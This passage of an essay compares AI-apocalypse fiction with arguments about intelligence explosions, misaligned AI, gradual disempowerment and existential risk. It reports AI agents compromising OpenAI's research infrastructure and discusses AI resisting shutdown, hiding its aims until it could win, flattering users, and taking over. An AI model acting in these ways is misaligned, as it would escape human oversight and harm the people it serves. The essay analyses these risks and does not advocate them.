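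Geometric growth is exponential growth. If Skynet's ability doubled every day, it would be more than 33 million times greater after twenty-five days, and it would double again on the twenty-sixth, so nothing in the curve makes the twenty-fifth day special. Catastrophe comes on 29 August because Cameron and his co-writer William Wisher added self-awareness, frightened operators and a stock of missiles.

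The heroes try to stop all this from happening. They are Sarah Connor, her ten-year-old son John, who will lead the human resistance, and a captured Terminator that the resistance has reprogrammed and sent back to protect him. Engineers at a company named Cyberdyne are building Skynet's processor from the wreckage of an earlier Terminator, so Skynet's technology comes partly from its own future. The heroes destroy the laboratory and melt down the old parts. The friendly Terminator then has itself melted too, because its head contains another chip. In the script reprinted in ST News' *Terminator II*, it tells John, "It must end here... or I am the future".

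That script then moves to a park in Washington on 11 July 2029, where children play on a climbing frame seen burning in an earlier dream sequence. Sarah, now 64, says into a tape recorder that the date passed and "There was no Judgment Day". She says she wanted to run down the street yelling but got drunk instead. John is a senator with children of his own, and she says he is still fighting, now against "those who build the wrong machines".

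Cameron filmed the park scene and then cut it. Wisher, in Cranswick's *Exclusive Interview* (2017), recalls that a preview audience did not much care for it. Cameron took spare footage of a road, shot for the drive to Cyberdyne, and the two men wrote a new narration overnight to fit its length. The released film closes on that dark road as Sarah says, "The unknown future rolls toward us", a line quoted in SlashFilm's *The Terminator 2 Alternate Ending That Would've Killed The Franchise*. She faces that future with hope for the first time because a machine has learned the value of a human life. The park scene survives in a collectors' version that Paste's *Battle of the Cuts* calls the Ultimate Cut.

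People can change the future in both versions, but only the park ending reveals whether they succeeded. There Sarah is looking back over three decades, so viewers learn that the plan worked, whereas on the road she is speaking before August 1997 and cannot know whether it did. Wisher came to prefer the road because the park was "almost a little too happy" and the open ending was more cautionary, since the heroes have won for now but must stay vigilant. Kermode quotes Henry James's complaint about novels that finish with "a distribution at the last of prizes, pensions, husbands, wives, babies", which describes the park scene well.

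The park scene has one advantage as a warning, which is that it suggests what to do. Destroying one laboratory is a weak defence against a technology that many companies could develop, and if Vinge was right about competition, somebody else would soon build the same thing. Sarah acknowledges this in her remark about the wrong machines, and her son's job in the Senate suggests a response, which is to keep making laws. The road scene that Cameron chose is a better ending, but it urges caution without suggesting how to act on it.

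James Cameron's comments on fate suggest both that the future is fixed and that it can be changed. In Syd Field's *James Cameron Terminator 2*, he says he wanted to convey that "everything has already been written". He then asks what would happen if somebody could pull history aside like a rope stretched between two points and cut it, leaving the Terminator remembering a future that will never exist. In the finished film, the future can be changed. Arnold Schwarzenegger, who played the Terminator, summed this up for The Ringer (2021) as "no fate but what we make for ourselves".

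*Terminator 3: Rise of the Machines* (2003) reverses this. A new Terminator tells John that Judgment Day is inevitable and that he only postponed it, and the film ends with the missiles launching. SF Encyclopedia calls it a film about how nobody can control technological progress. SlashFilm suspects that the park scene was cut partly because it didn't help the franchise, whose sequels need a war, though Wisher mentions only the preview and the tone. The third film kept the catastrophe and moved it from 1997 to a later date, as the believers of the year 1000 had done with theirs.

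### The Rapture for nerds

Robert Geraci, a professor of religious studies in New York, argues that some famous nonfiction about AI has the same structure as religious prophecy. He compared the writing of Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec with ancient Jewish and Christian texts, including 4 Ezra, 2 Baruch, 1 Corinthians and Revelation, and named the modern version Apocalyptic AI. *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism* (Geraci and Robinson, 2019) summarises his case.

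| Stage | Jewish and Christian apocalypse | Moravec and Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|
| A corrupt world | The faithful suffer in an evil age | Brains learn slowly, and bodies die |
| A rupture | God overthrows the present order | Machines overtake human intelligence |
| New bodies | The dead rise in bodies that cannot decay | People copy their minds into machines |
| A new world | The New Jerusalem | Thinking machinery fills the universe |

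Geraci also finds a closer match in Revelation, where Christ reigns on Earth for a thousand years before God destroys and replaces it. Moravec and Kurzweil likewise expect technology to create a paradise on Earth first and to end biological life only later.

The Scottish novelist Ken MacLeod made this comparison in *The Cassini Division* (1998), where the singularity is "the Rapture for nerds". The Rapture is the belief, common among American evangelicals, that Christ will lift the faithful up to heaven before a time of terrible suffering on Earth. The joke is that clever people who laugh at this belief have their own version, with computers in place of Christ. Doctorow and Stross adapted the phrase for the title of their 2012 novel.

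Defenders of the singularity can reply that a shared shape doesn't show whether a prediction is true. A nineteenth-century campaigner for sewers could have described a filthy city, a great public work, healthier bodies and a new kind of town, and would have been right. The four stages are loose enough to fit almost any promise of a much better life, so the resemblance doesn't prove that Moravec and Kurzweil borrowed them. The two-stage history is better evidence of borrowing because it is more specific, though an engineer might independently expect machines to be useful before they are dominant.

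The comparison fits Moravec and Kurzweil closely, because both promise that people will escape death. But it hardly fits Bostrom's paperclip maker, which rewards nobody, judges nobody and leaves no new world for anyone to live in. Vinge allowed for both extinction and a golden age, and he promised no one a place in the golden age. Geraci was writing mainly about Moravec and Kurzweil, so these examples do not refute him, but they show that the joke leaves out much of the worry about AI.

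People can settle claims about machines by examining the machines. After Altman's remark in July 2026, experts in the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026) said AI could not yet learn as it goes or make itself smarter. A theologian's opinion of Altman's imagery would not help decide whether they were right.

The shape still affects how much a large following should count as evidence. Suppose a belief this comforting would win a large following nine times in ten if it were true and eight times in ten if it were false. Someone who gave it a 50 per cent chance of being true should raise that only to about 53 per cent on learning that it had a large following. So Geraci's argument gives a good reason to discount believers' enthusiasm, but no reason to discount a measurement. It also suggests looking hardest at the claims that console people most and have the least support,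 such as the claim that a copied mind would be the same person who died.

How people respond to a missed date is another useful test. Kermode distinguished fictions, which people knowingly use to make sense of things, from myths, which are fictions people have forgotten they made up, and from hypotheses, which evidence can disprove. AI researchers have missed many dates. In 1957 Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and in 1970 Marvin Minsky expected human-level machines in three to eight years. Popular Science treats these as the failures of a faith. But a computer did beat the world champion in 1997, thirty years late, and the result was plain to everyone. A forecaster who says in advance what would count as success and accepts the result is working with a hypothesis, while one who sets a new date after each failure and never says what would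 make them stop has a myth in Kermode's sense.

### Endings without renewal

Stories about the end of the world usually leave some survivors. *And Then There Was Nothing*, a book chapter on apocalypse in myth, fiction and film, traces this pattern from Noah's ark to Hollywood. In the Norse story of Ragnarök, fire consumes the Earth, which then rises green from the sea, and two human survivors repopulate it. The chapter describes such stories as morality tales, in which the survivors learn a lesson but often repeat the old mistakes. In a modern example, Stephen King's *The Stand* (1978), a pandemic kills almost everyone, and some of the survivors give their lives to defeat evil and bring in a new era of peace.

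*Before the End* (France, 2023), a doctoral thesis at Newcastle University, examines American novels that don't offer this comfort. Sarah France calls them extinction narratives and defines them strictly. They take place before a catastrophe that nobody is likely to survive. Nobody finds a solution, and no chapter shows people rebuilding. The cause is never divine, and the dead don't go to heaven. Her examples include Ben H. Winters's *World of Trouble* (2014), in which a detective pursues a last case while an asteroid approaches.

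Nevil Shute's *On the Beach* (1957) ends without renewal after a disaster that people caused with their own technology. A nuclear war has killed everyone in the northern hemisphere, and the people of Melbourne wait for the fallout to drift south. Nobody finds a shelter or a cure. People plant gardens they will never see bloom, and when the sickness comes they take the suicide pills that the government has handed out.

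France uses Kermode to explain how the usual ending, a catastrophe with survivors, divides time into a before and an after, and how the after makes the deaths look necessary for a better world. She thinks this is a dangerous way to write about climate change, which has no single moment of disaster and no clear villain. Readers who have repeatedly seen humanity pull through may assume that it always will, and so put off acting. Novels that end in extinction remove that assurance and treat human beings as one more species that can die out.

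Her reading of the novels is careful, but she studies texts, and the claim about complacency is about how readers respond. An ending with no way out could also encourage people to do nothing. The characters in *World of Trouble* cannot deflect the asteroid, so a reader learns how people might behave in the last days but nothing about preventing the disaster. *On the Beach* works better as a warning because governments chose the war, even though the people in Melbourne had no say in it. An ending without renewal therefore helps a warning only when the writer has also shown when somebody could have prevented the catastrophe.

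Even the bleakest of these books end before the last death. Extinction would leave nobody to tell the story, so France's novelists stop while people are still waiting for it, and Shute stops as his characters die one by one. Campbell avoided the problem in 1932 by having a machine narrate. This also softened his ending, since a narrator who outlives humanity is a kind of renewal.

Endings also raise the question of whose survival counts as renewal. France cites Audra Mitchell and Aadita Chaudhury, who argue that stories about the end of the world usually cast white characters as both the people most at risk and the ones who will save everybody. Syed Mustafa Ali made a similar criticism of Geraci's account of Apocalyptic AI, which he thought left out race and colonialism. In *Moon of the Crusted Snow* (2018), by the Anishinaabe writer Waubgeshig Rice, the power fails and an elder in a northern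 Indigenous community finds the word apocalypse silly. In her view, her people's world ended long ago, when settlers took their land, and they have lived through more endings since. If she is right, whether an event ends human history as the reader knows it depends a good deal on who the reader is.

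## Does faster progress lead to catastrophe? The arguments beside the plots

Unlike a novelist, anyone who argues that accelerating progress will end the world in reality has to defend every step. The best-known argument starts with the intelligence explosion that I. J. Good described in 1965. He wrote that the machine that set it off would be the last invention people ever had to make, if it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) examined what would follow if it was not docile. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the strongest claim in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

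The argument has five premises.

1. AI systems can do AI research.
2. The returns are large enough for each round of improvement to be faster than the one before.
3. The resulting systems want something other than what people want.
4. People cannot correct this in time.
5. The loss is permanent.

All five premises have to be true, so modest doubts about each add up. Someone who gives each premise a 90 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give all five together a 59 per cent chance. At 80 per cent each, the combined chance is 33 per cent, and at 50 per cent each it is 3 per cent. These figures cover only one route to catastrophe. People could also lose control slowly, without an explosion or a disloyal machine.

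### Machines that do AI research

In late 2025 the evidence for Good's loop looked weak. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) checked each step of Good's argument against the previous three years and found no case of the sustained self-improvement that Good had described. Experiments designed to produce it gave modest gains for a cycle or two and then levelled off, and human teams had devised every major advance in AI model design. El Louadi, who teaches management in Tunis, concluded that fear of superintelligence mostly distracts people from job losses, surveillance and the few companies that own most of the computing power.

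Within a year OpenAI had an "automated research intern", according to its *Research acceleration* (2026). The system carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Before June the company's AI agents worked less in total than its research staff, but by mid-August they were putting in 3.1 working days for every day the staff worked. People still had to step in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed. The agents also did very little high-level planning, whereas Good's machine would have to decide what was worth trying.

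METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, spent eleven weeks investigating the same question at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, quotes the findings at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. As of October 2026, METR thinks Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise it. Scores on Anthropic's index of benchmarks have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, so one year brought roughly two years of progress at the earlier pace. METR attributes most of the current speed-up to AI. El Louadi finished his review on 30 November 2025, weeks after the faster period began.

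Outsiders can check little of this. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the cuts in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details could show other companies how to go faster. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam, a science fiction novelist who also writes about technology, reports a rival explanation from the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think higher spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but a company can also spend more on staff and experiments.

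People's reports of their own productivity are unreliable. Anthropic employees using its best internal model said it made them about twelve times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The technology news site The Decoder reports that Anthropic's developers wrote eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as before they had coding agents, a figure the company says overstates the real gain. In a METR (2026) survey published in May, technical workers estimated that AI had doubled the value of their work by March, with METR's own staff giving the lowest estimates of any group.

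They had reason for caution. In early 2025 METR had asked experienced programmers to do some tasks with AI and some without, and the tasks done with AI took 19 per cent longer. In a later experiment, METR (2026) found that the same programmers took about 18 per cent less time with AI and new recruits about 4 per cent less, though both margins of error include no effect. Programmers who expected the most from AI were less likely to take part, so the true time saving is probably larger.

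A twelvefold gain for individuals is compatible with a twofold gain for the company. If AI did 55 per cent of the research work twelve times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the research as a whole would go about twice as fast. Even if that 55 per cent took no time at all, the speedup would be only 2.2 times, because people would still have to do the other 45 per cent at the old speed.

METR also measures the length of the software tasks that AI can complete, based on how long they would take a human programmer. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives four minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, forty minutes for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, three hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and twelve hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. That is a 180-fold increase in 35 months. In its January update, METR (2026) estimated that the length had doubled about every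 196 days over the whole record but every 131 days since 2023, so growth has sped up.

The newest figures are rough because the best models now solve nearly all the test tasks. METR's range for Opus 4.6 is 5 to 66 hours. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, also objects that the headline numbers are based on a success rate of only 50 per cent. He gives 16 hours for Anthropic's Mythos on that basis, whereas Naam gives 4 hours at an 80 per cent success rate.

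Naam's main objection is that AI is less reliable in ordinary work than on tests, because real requests are messier than test questions. He calculates from the companies' own data that AI reaches 80 per cent success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and sixteen at OpenAI. This is a strong objection to claims that AI could soon run research alone, but a weaker one to claims that it speeds research up, because an agent that often fails can still save time if people spot the failures quickly. AI can therefore do much of the labour of AI research but not yet direct it.

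### Whether each round is faster than the last

AI that does research may still run into increasingly hard problems. Suppose AI systems do all the research, and their first year of work doubles the amount they can do in a day. If each further doubling takes *k* times as much work as the one before, it takes *k*/2 times as long, because the systems now do twice as much work per day.

If *k* is 1.5, the rounds take 12 months, then 9, then just under 7, and infinitely many of them fit into four years. If *k* is 2, every round takes a year and growth is exponential. If *k* is 3, the rounds take 12, 18 and 27 months, and progress slows down. An intelligence explosion requires *k* to stay below 2.

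The philosopher David Thorstad makes the best-known case against runaway progress in "Against the Singularity Hypothesis" (2024). He argues that researchers find the easy ideas first, so later ones take more work. He adds that one stage of research that nobody can speed up holds back the rest, and that physics limits how small and cool chips can get. Thorstad draws on the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that keeping chip density doubling on schedule took about eighteen times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s.

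That eighteenfold rise is weaker evidence against an explosion than it seems. Chip density doubled about 21 times over the period, so each doubling needed only about 15 per cent more work than the one before, which makes *k* about 1.15. This history would favour an explosion if denser chips turned directly into more research, but somebody has to build the factories, make the chips and run the experiments. So Thorstad's points about bottlenecks and physical limits are stronger than his point about ideas.

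OpenAI similarly predicts that the tasks AI does worst will become the important bottlenecks, and that computing power may constrain progress more as other obstacles disappear. METR saw no evidence of a serious bottleneck at Anthropic in the next twelve months, but it changed its mind several times as it learned more, and Anthropic redacted the analysis. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) changed their forecasting model in August because a better method helps only after a company has trained a new system with it. This made very fast takeoffs less likely in their forecast, because training time sets a minimum gap between generations, which keeps growth finite.

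El Louadi makes a less convincing version of the objection. He notes that yearly spending on AI research rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion between 2020 and 2025, while the yearly gain on a well-known exam for AI models shrank from 16.1 points to 3.6. But scores cannot exceed 100 per cent, so the gains had to shrink as models approached full marks.

The doubled pace METR reported doesn't establish the value of *k*, because better tools could double the pace once and then stop helping. Decisive evidence would be a pace that kept rising while the number of researchers and chips stayed the same, and nobody has published that. But catastrophe may not require an explosion. If a company made ten years of progress in one year, governments would have very little time to respond, even if growth then levelled off.

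### Machines with the wrong aims

Bostrom argues that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, so a cleverer machine would not automatically be a kinder one. He also argues that a machine with nearly any goal would have reason to keep running and gather resources, since it can achieve little once switched off. Yudkowsky and Soares add that developers train an AI by rewarding behaviour they like, not by writing aims into it, so its aims may only resemble theirs. They compare this with evolution, which favoured people who liked sugar because it provides energy, though people later invented sweeteners that provide none.

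El Louadi replies that today's models flatter users and agree with them too readily, which hardly looks like a cold pursuit of power. He adds that the rate of catastrophic failures has fallen steeply every year. But flattery is a minor example of the problem that Yudkowsky and Soares describe. Developers wanted helpful answers, rewarded the answers that people liked, and got models that please people.

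The events of 2026 are harder for him to answer. On 20 July OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it uses for training, after discovering that its own agents had compromised its research infrastructure. The company clearly could not rely on the agents to do only what it wanted. Whether they had lasting aims of their own is a separate question. Sienicki and Sienicki allow that resources and continued operation can be useful to a system whatever its objective, but deny that every capable AI must therefore seek power. This is probably the hardest of the five premises to test, because nobody can yet examine a system far more capable than people at everything.

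### Whether people could correct it in time

Yudkowsky and Soares think people will get only one attempt to make a safe AI that is powerful enough to defeat humanity. Engineers usually learn from failures, but the first such AI would have to be safe before anyone had seen how a system like it behaves.

The AI pioneer Yann LeCun expects a long contest of attack and defence that neither side wins for good. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) compares his reasoning with that of the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, using their interviews with the podcaster Lex Fridman. LeCun imagines everyone having an AI assistant that blocks manipulation by hostile AI systems, as a spam filter blocks junk mail. He also expects breakthroughs to spread through the industry too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead. Yampolskiy thinks that making a self-modifying system safe for ever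 would be like writing the most complicated program in history without one bug, and that humanity would get no second chance after extinction.

Both men consider extinction unacceptable and agree about what AI can do now. Koçak and colleagues found that in the interviews' 209 conclusions about existential risk, the two sides also seldom disagreed about present facts, and mostly differed over forecasts and what causes what. LeCun's defence depends on the protective assistants being both as clever as the attackers and loyal to their users, which his opponents deny. If nobody knows how to give an AI the right aims, nobody knows how to give them to the assistants either.

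OpenAI's experience last summer gives some support to each side. People noticed the compromised infrastructure, and the company paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its newest models for two weeks. On 7 August it further restricted its Astra models because of early signs that they might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week the computing power devoted to those models fell by 59 per cent, but researchers moved much of their work to other models, which offset about 85 per cent of the drop. The company corrected a particular system, while its research as a whole continued at nearly the same scale.

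People then began to demand policies to slow the pace, including some who run the companies. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reported that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wanted a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI backed him, while Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia and President Trump disagreed.

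In his November essay "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2", Amodei opposed a general pause but proposed waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. A 90-day wait would limit Good's loop to about four generations a year, however clever the machines were. It would work only if every leading company in every country observed it, and Vinge had argued in 1993 that the advantage of going first would defeat any such ban.

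### Whether the loss is permanent

Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people live far apart and in very different circumstances, so anyone who predicts extinction has to explain why all their efforts to survive and adapt would fail. This is a strong objection to most plots about war or disease, since a virus doesn't search for the people it has missed. A machine trying to take the planet's resources could search for them, or it could take the farmland and leave them to starve.

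But a machine that killed everyone too early would lose the people who run its power stations and chip factories. Čapek's robots make roughly this mistake when they kill the only people who might have worked out how to make more robots. A more careful machine would wait until it could maintain itself, which would give people more time to notice what it was doing.

### Losing control without a decisive moment

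Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control even if no machine rebelled and progress stayed gradual. Economies, governments and cultures now serve people fairly well, partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, but more because these systems need human work. In the United States, pay for labour has stayed at around 60 per cent of national output for over a century, and household spending is about 70 per cent of output.

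If machines do the work better and more cheaply, most income no longer goes to workers. Firms that insist on human oversight lose business to firms that don't. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has little reason to represent its citizens. Companies can use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which makes them richer still. A government that tries to protect workers then comes under pressure from the companies it wants to restrain.

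In the milder version, people stay prosperous but decide less and less. In the harsher one, machines outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, so people cannot meet their basic needs even as the economy booms. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping this, and that building AI systems which do what their designers intend would not be enough.

In a 2025 scenario by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, many smaller harms from AI, including manipulation, surveillance, security failures and economic upheaval, gradually weaken institutions until a series of shocks makes them collapse suddenly. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) also treats gradual loss of control as a risk, with no single responsible AI and no defining event. If catastrophe developed this way, most prevention would have to happen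 after companies release their systems, by managing how society uses AI and making sure people can still afford what they need.

Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that nobody in these scenarios fights back. He says that both accounts include feedback that makes things worse but none that restrains the process. People have resisted disruptive machinery before. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm workers broke threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. He expects lasting conflict between people whose living depends on AI and people who have lost theirs to it. He also doubts that the United States, China and the European Union, with their different institutions, would all lose control in the same way.

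He is right that a passive public is implausible, but most of his examples involve workers whom employers still needed. Screenwriters could strike because the studios wanted scripts. Kulveit and colleagues argue that even much worse regimes depended on their people and tended to collapse if they failed to support them. If AI is going to end that dependence, resistance has to succeed first. Labour's share of national output is worth watching, because a steady fall would mean that people's bargaining power was shrinking.

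The gradual account is easier to believe at first because it does not assume ever faster rounds of improvement or disloyal machines. But it requires people all over the world to fail to correct a visible problem for many years, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares's argument requires them to fail only once.

### Whether speed itself is dangerous

Good believed that delay was the greater danger. He wrote that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine" (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*). He could be right if humanity faces some risk every year, such as nuclear war, until better technology removes it.

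A risk of 0.1 per cent a year over 1,000 years leaves a 37 per cent chance of survival. If faster progress took humanity through the same development in 50 years at the same yearly risk, the chance of survival would be 95 per cent. If it also made each year ten times as dangerous, raising the yearly risk to 1 per cent, the chance would be 61 per cent. Going twenty times as fast lowers the chance of survival only if it makes each year more than about twenty times as dangerous.

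If each invention carries a fixed risk of catastrophe, the speed of progress doesn't change the total risk. A hundred inventions that each have a 1 per cent chance of wiping out humanity leave a 37 per cent chance of survival, whether they arrive over a thousand years or over fifty. Speed does add risk if it makes each invention more dangerous, for instance because nobody has time to test it. If it raised the risk per invention from 1 to 3 per cent, the chance of survival would drop to 5 per cent.

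"Existential Risk and Growth" (2024), by Leopold Aschenbrenner and the economist Philip Trammell, models a society in which new technology raises living standards but can also raise the yearly risk of catastrophe. The society can give up some consumption to buy safety. Faster growth shortens the time spent at each dangerous level of technology. It also makes people richer sooner, and richer people will pay more for safety because they gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose. Under good policy, the yearly risk rises and later falls, and faster growth makes it fall sooner.

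The conclusion depends on somebody spending the new wealth on safety. Aschenbrenner and Trammell accept that acceleration can raise the total risk if policy fails badly enough or if the acceleration creates enough danger. Racing AI companies come close to meeting both conditions, because each company bears the disadvantages of its own caution while everyone shares the benefit. The model supports growth in general better than it supports speeding up a technology whose makers say they want to slow down.

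Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019) is about technologies that might yet be discovered. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white or grey, meaning useful or mixed, but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His example is a world where anyone could make a nuclear bomb by passing an electric current through metal placed between two sheets of glass. Nuclear bombs happen to be physically difficult to make, but nobody knew that in advance.

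If the urn contains a black ball and people keep drawing, they will eventually find it, however slowly they draw. The outcome then depends on whether governments can by that time stop individuals from using such a technology and countries from racing to use it first. They can't reliably do either today. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a similar problem, a gap between what AI systems can do and people's capacity to monitor and interrupt them. Speed matters on this view because it can widen the gap. Slower invention helps only if people use the extra time to improve their institutions, and Bostrom's own remedies, worldwide surveillance and stronger global government, could end in a permanent dictatorship.

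### Plots and arguments side by side

The table compares three plots with the two main arguments. The entries for *Terminator 2* describe the future its heroes try to prevent.

| | *R.U.R.* | *Terminator 2* | *Accelerando* | Yudkowsky and Soares | Kulveit and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motive | Contempt for idle masters | Self-defence against being switched off | Competition | Aims that leave people out | Ordinary pressures on firms and states |
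| Speed | About ten years | Twenty-five days | Decades | Fast once AI is capable enough | Gradual, with no sudden jump |
| Number of actors | One factory and a worldwide mass of robots | One computer | Many companies and machine minds | One AI is enough | Most of society |
| Warning signs | Births stop, and some robots disobey | Very rapid learning | Visible to everyone for years | Possibly none, since a clever AI would hide its aims | Many, but each looks like normal progress |
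| Chance of resistance | A brief siege, which people lose | A war that people can win | Escape | Almost none | Good early on, then shrinking |
| Survivors | One man | Enough to fight back | A few emigrants, and damaged copies of the dead | Nobody | Perhaps everyone at first, without power |

The films differ most from the arguments in showing a war that humans can win. A machine that kept improving at Skynet's early rate would not still be fighting people with guns in 2029, thirty-two years after it launched the missiles. In the arguments, people have to resist before the machines are able to win. The films give them a fair chance afterwards, which makes a better plot and teaches audiences that it is safe to wait.

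The other clear difference between the films and the arguments is malice, though it is less sharp than critics of the films tend to suggest. Neither argument depends on a machine that hates anyone. But Skynet attacks because its operators try to switch it off, which fits Bostrom's claim that almost any goal gives a machine reason to keep running. The robots in Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands" (1947) don't act from hatred either. They have orders to serve people and guard them from harm, so they forbid anything that risks injury and use medicine to make people content with having nothing to do.

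The stories and the arguments agree most closely on how people give up control. The government in *Colossus: The Forbin Project* locks itself out because that seems safer than leaving people in charge. In *Accelerando*, competition takes control away from anyone who stays human, and Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to drive out firms that keep people in charge.

A film has to let its audience see the danger coming, but Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Soares think a sufficiently capable AI would behave well until it was sure of winning, so good behaviour would prove little. This makes their argument difficult to refute, because both good and bad behaviour fit it. Less capable systems should still make clumsy attempts that people catch, as OpenAI caught its agents in July 2026. Nobody outside the companies can say how many similar attempts went unnoticed.

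## How these stories picture the long-run future

Disputes about AI mostly concern the next few years or decades, but philosophers such as Bostrom care so much about the outcome because so much time could follow it. In the older tradition of science fiction, human history runs on for millions or billions of years, through many disasters and recoveries, while in stories of runaway progress one event within a single lifetime determines the whole future.

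### Two billion years or twenty-five days

Stapledon's *Last and First Men* (1930) is written as a history that the last human species dictates to a writer of our own day. It covers about two billion years and eighteen human species, of which ours is the first. We fight a series of wars, form a world state and use up the fossil fuels, and civilisation collapses. About 100,000 years later a new civilisation arises in Patagonia. It ends when rioters at a mine accidentally set off an underground explosion that makes most of the Earth's surface uninhabitable for millions of years. Thirty-five people survive at the North Pole, and ten million years later their descendants have become the Second Men.

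In Olaf Stapledon's *Last and First Men*, the Third Men breed enormous brains, called the Fourth Men, to help govern their society. The brains become tyrants, win the war that follows and kill nearly all their makers. A writer today would call this a takeover by superintelligence and would probably end the book there. Stapledon's brains eventually reach the limits of their science, conclude that they cannot understand the universe without bodies and emotions, and design the Fifth Men, who get rid of them. Thirteen more species follow, on Venus and then on Neptune, before a disaster among the stars destroys the solar system.

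If the two billion years of Stapledon's story were compressed into one calendar year, an eighty-year life would last a little over a second. But he gave six of his sixteen chapters to our own species and covered hundreds of millions of years quickly near the end.

Isaac Asimov's "The Last Question" (1956) covers trillions of years in about a dozen pages. In 2061 two technicians celebrate because a giant computer has learned to run the whole Earth on sunlight. They realize that the Sun will burn out, and they ask the computer whether anyone could reverse entropy, the steady loss of usable energy. It replies that it doesn't have enough data. People ask again from a spaceship, from a crowded galaxy and as minds without bodies, and get the same reply. After the last stars have died and the last human mind has merged with the computer, it finds the answer and, with nobody left to tell, makes a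 new universe.

Asimov's people suffer no collapses, and their numbers double every ten years. One of them calculates that they will fill a thousand galaxies in a century and a million in a thousand years. The first figure is right, but at that rate a million galaxies would take only two hundred years. Growth doesn't answer the question, because the energy still runs out however far people advance. In *Entropy, Extropy, and Transhumanist Eschatology* (2013), Joshua Raulerson interprets the repeated question as exposing a weakness in extropianism, a movement that hopes technology will overcome every natural limit. He calls this weakness "the paradox of final ends".

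| Work | Time covered | How long the decisive change takes | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Last and First Men* | Two billion years | No single change decides the future | More human species, until the solar system is destroyed |
| "The Last Question" | Trillions of years | No single change until the very end | A new universe |
| *Accelerando* | Three generations, and a last story centuries later | A few decades | A machine economy and a few human emigrants |
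| *Terminator 2* | About 35 years, counting the war of 2029 | Twenty-five days | A war, or nothing if the heroes succeed |
| *Prime Intellect* | About six centuries | Less than a minute to master physics | Immortality, then an almost empty world |

Stapledon's *Darkness and the Light* (1942) gives humanity two possible futures, depending on whether a spiritual revival in Tibet can change the empires that threaten it. In one, people degenerate until fast-evolving rats wipe them out. In the other, they overthrow the empires and build a worldwide utopia. The book has no runaway technology, so the habit of reducing the future to a single turning point between ruin and utopia doesn't come only from ideas about accelerating technological growth.

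### What a single turning point leaves out

The most obvious omission from stories with one turning point is recovery. Suppose a civilisation collapses once every thousand years on average. If it never recovers, it lasts about a thousand years. If it recovers from nineteen collapses in twenty, it lasts about twenty thousand. Stapledon was probably too hopeful about what thirty-five survivors could do, but stories that ignore recovery can make the future look far too short.

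Stories sometimes have a good reason to leave out recovery. A superintelligence that has taken the planet's resources, unlike a plague or a war, would still be there when survivors tried to rebuild. Stapledon's brains are beaten only because they design the beings that replace them. The omission is harder to defend in a story about war or economic collapse, where the cause may be over within a few years.

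In stories of runaway progress, slow changes such as falling birth rates, drifting languages and new religions have no time to affect the outcome, because the machines develop faster. In Stapledon's *Last and First Men*, by contrast, the Second Men take ten million years to appear, and nobody decides that they should. Most runaway-progress plots also have only one planet and one attempt, so different civilisations don't usually get the chance to try different things. Stapledon's Patagonians can start again because the earlier civilisation has gone, and the galaxy in Vinge's *A Fire Upon the Deep* has room for many singularities.

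Ordinary politics also disappears from these stories because change comes too fast; a country can't hold an election in twenty-five days. Amber's campaign in *Accelerando* is a rare exception, and she loses. Politics is one of the main ways people correct mistakes, so without it the first decision looks like the only one that matters. The stories would be right to leave politics out if change really came that fast, but if it took decades, they would be omitting most of what people could do about it.

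### How much future there is to lose

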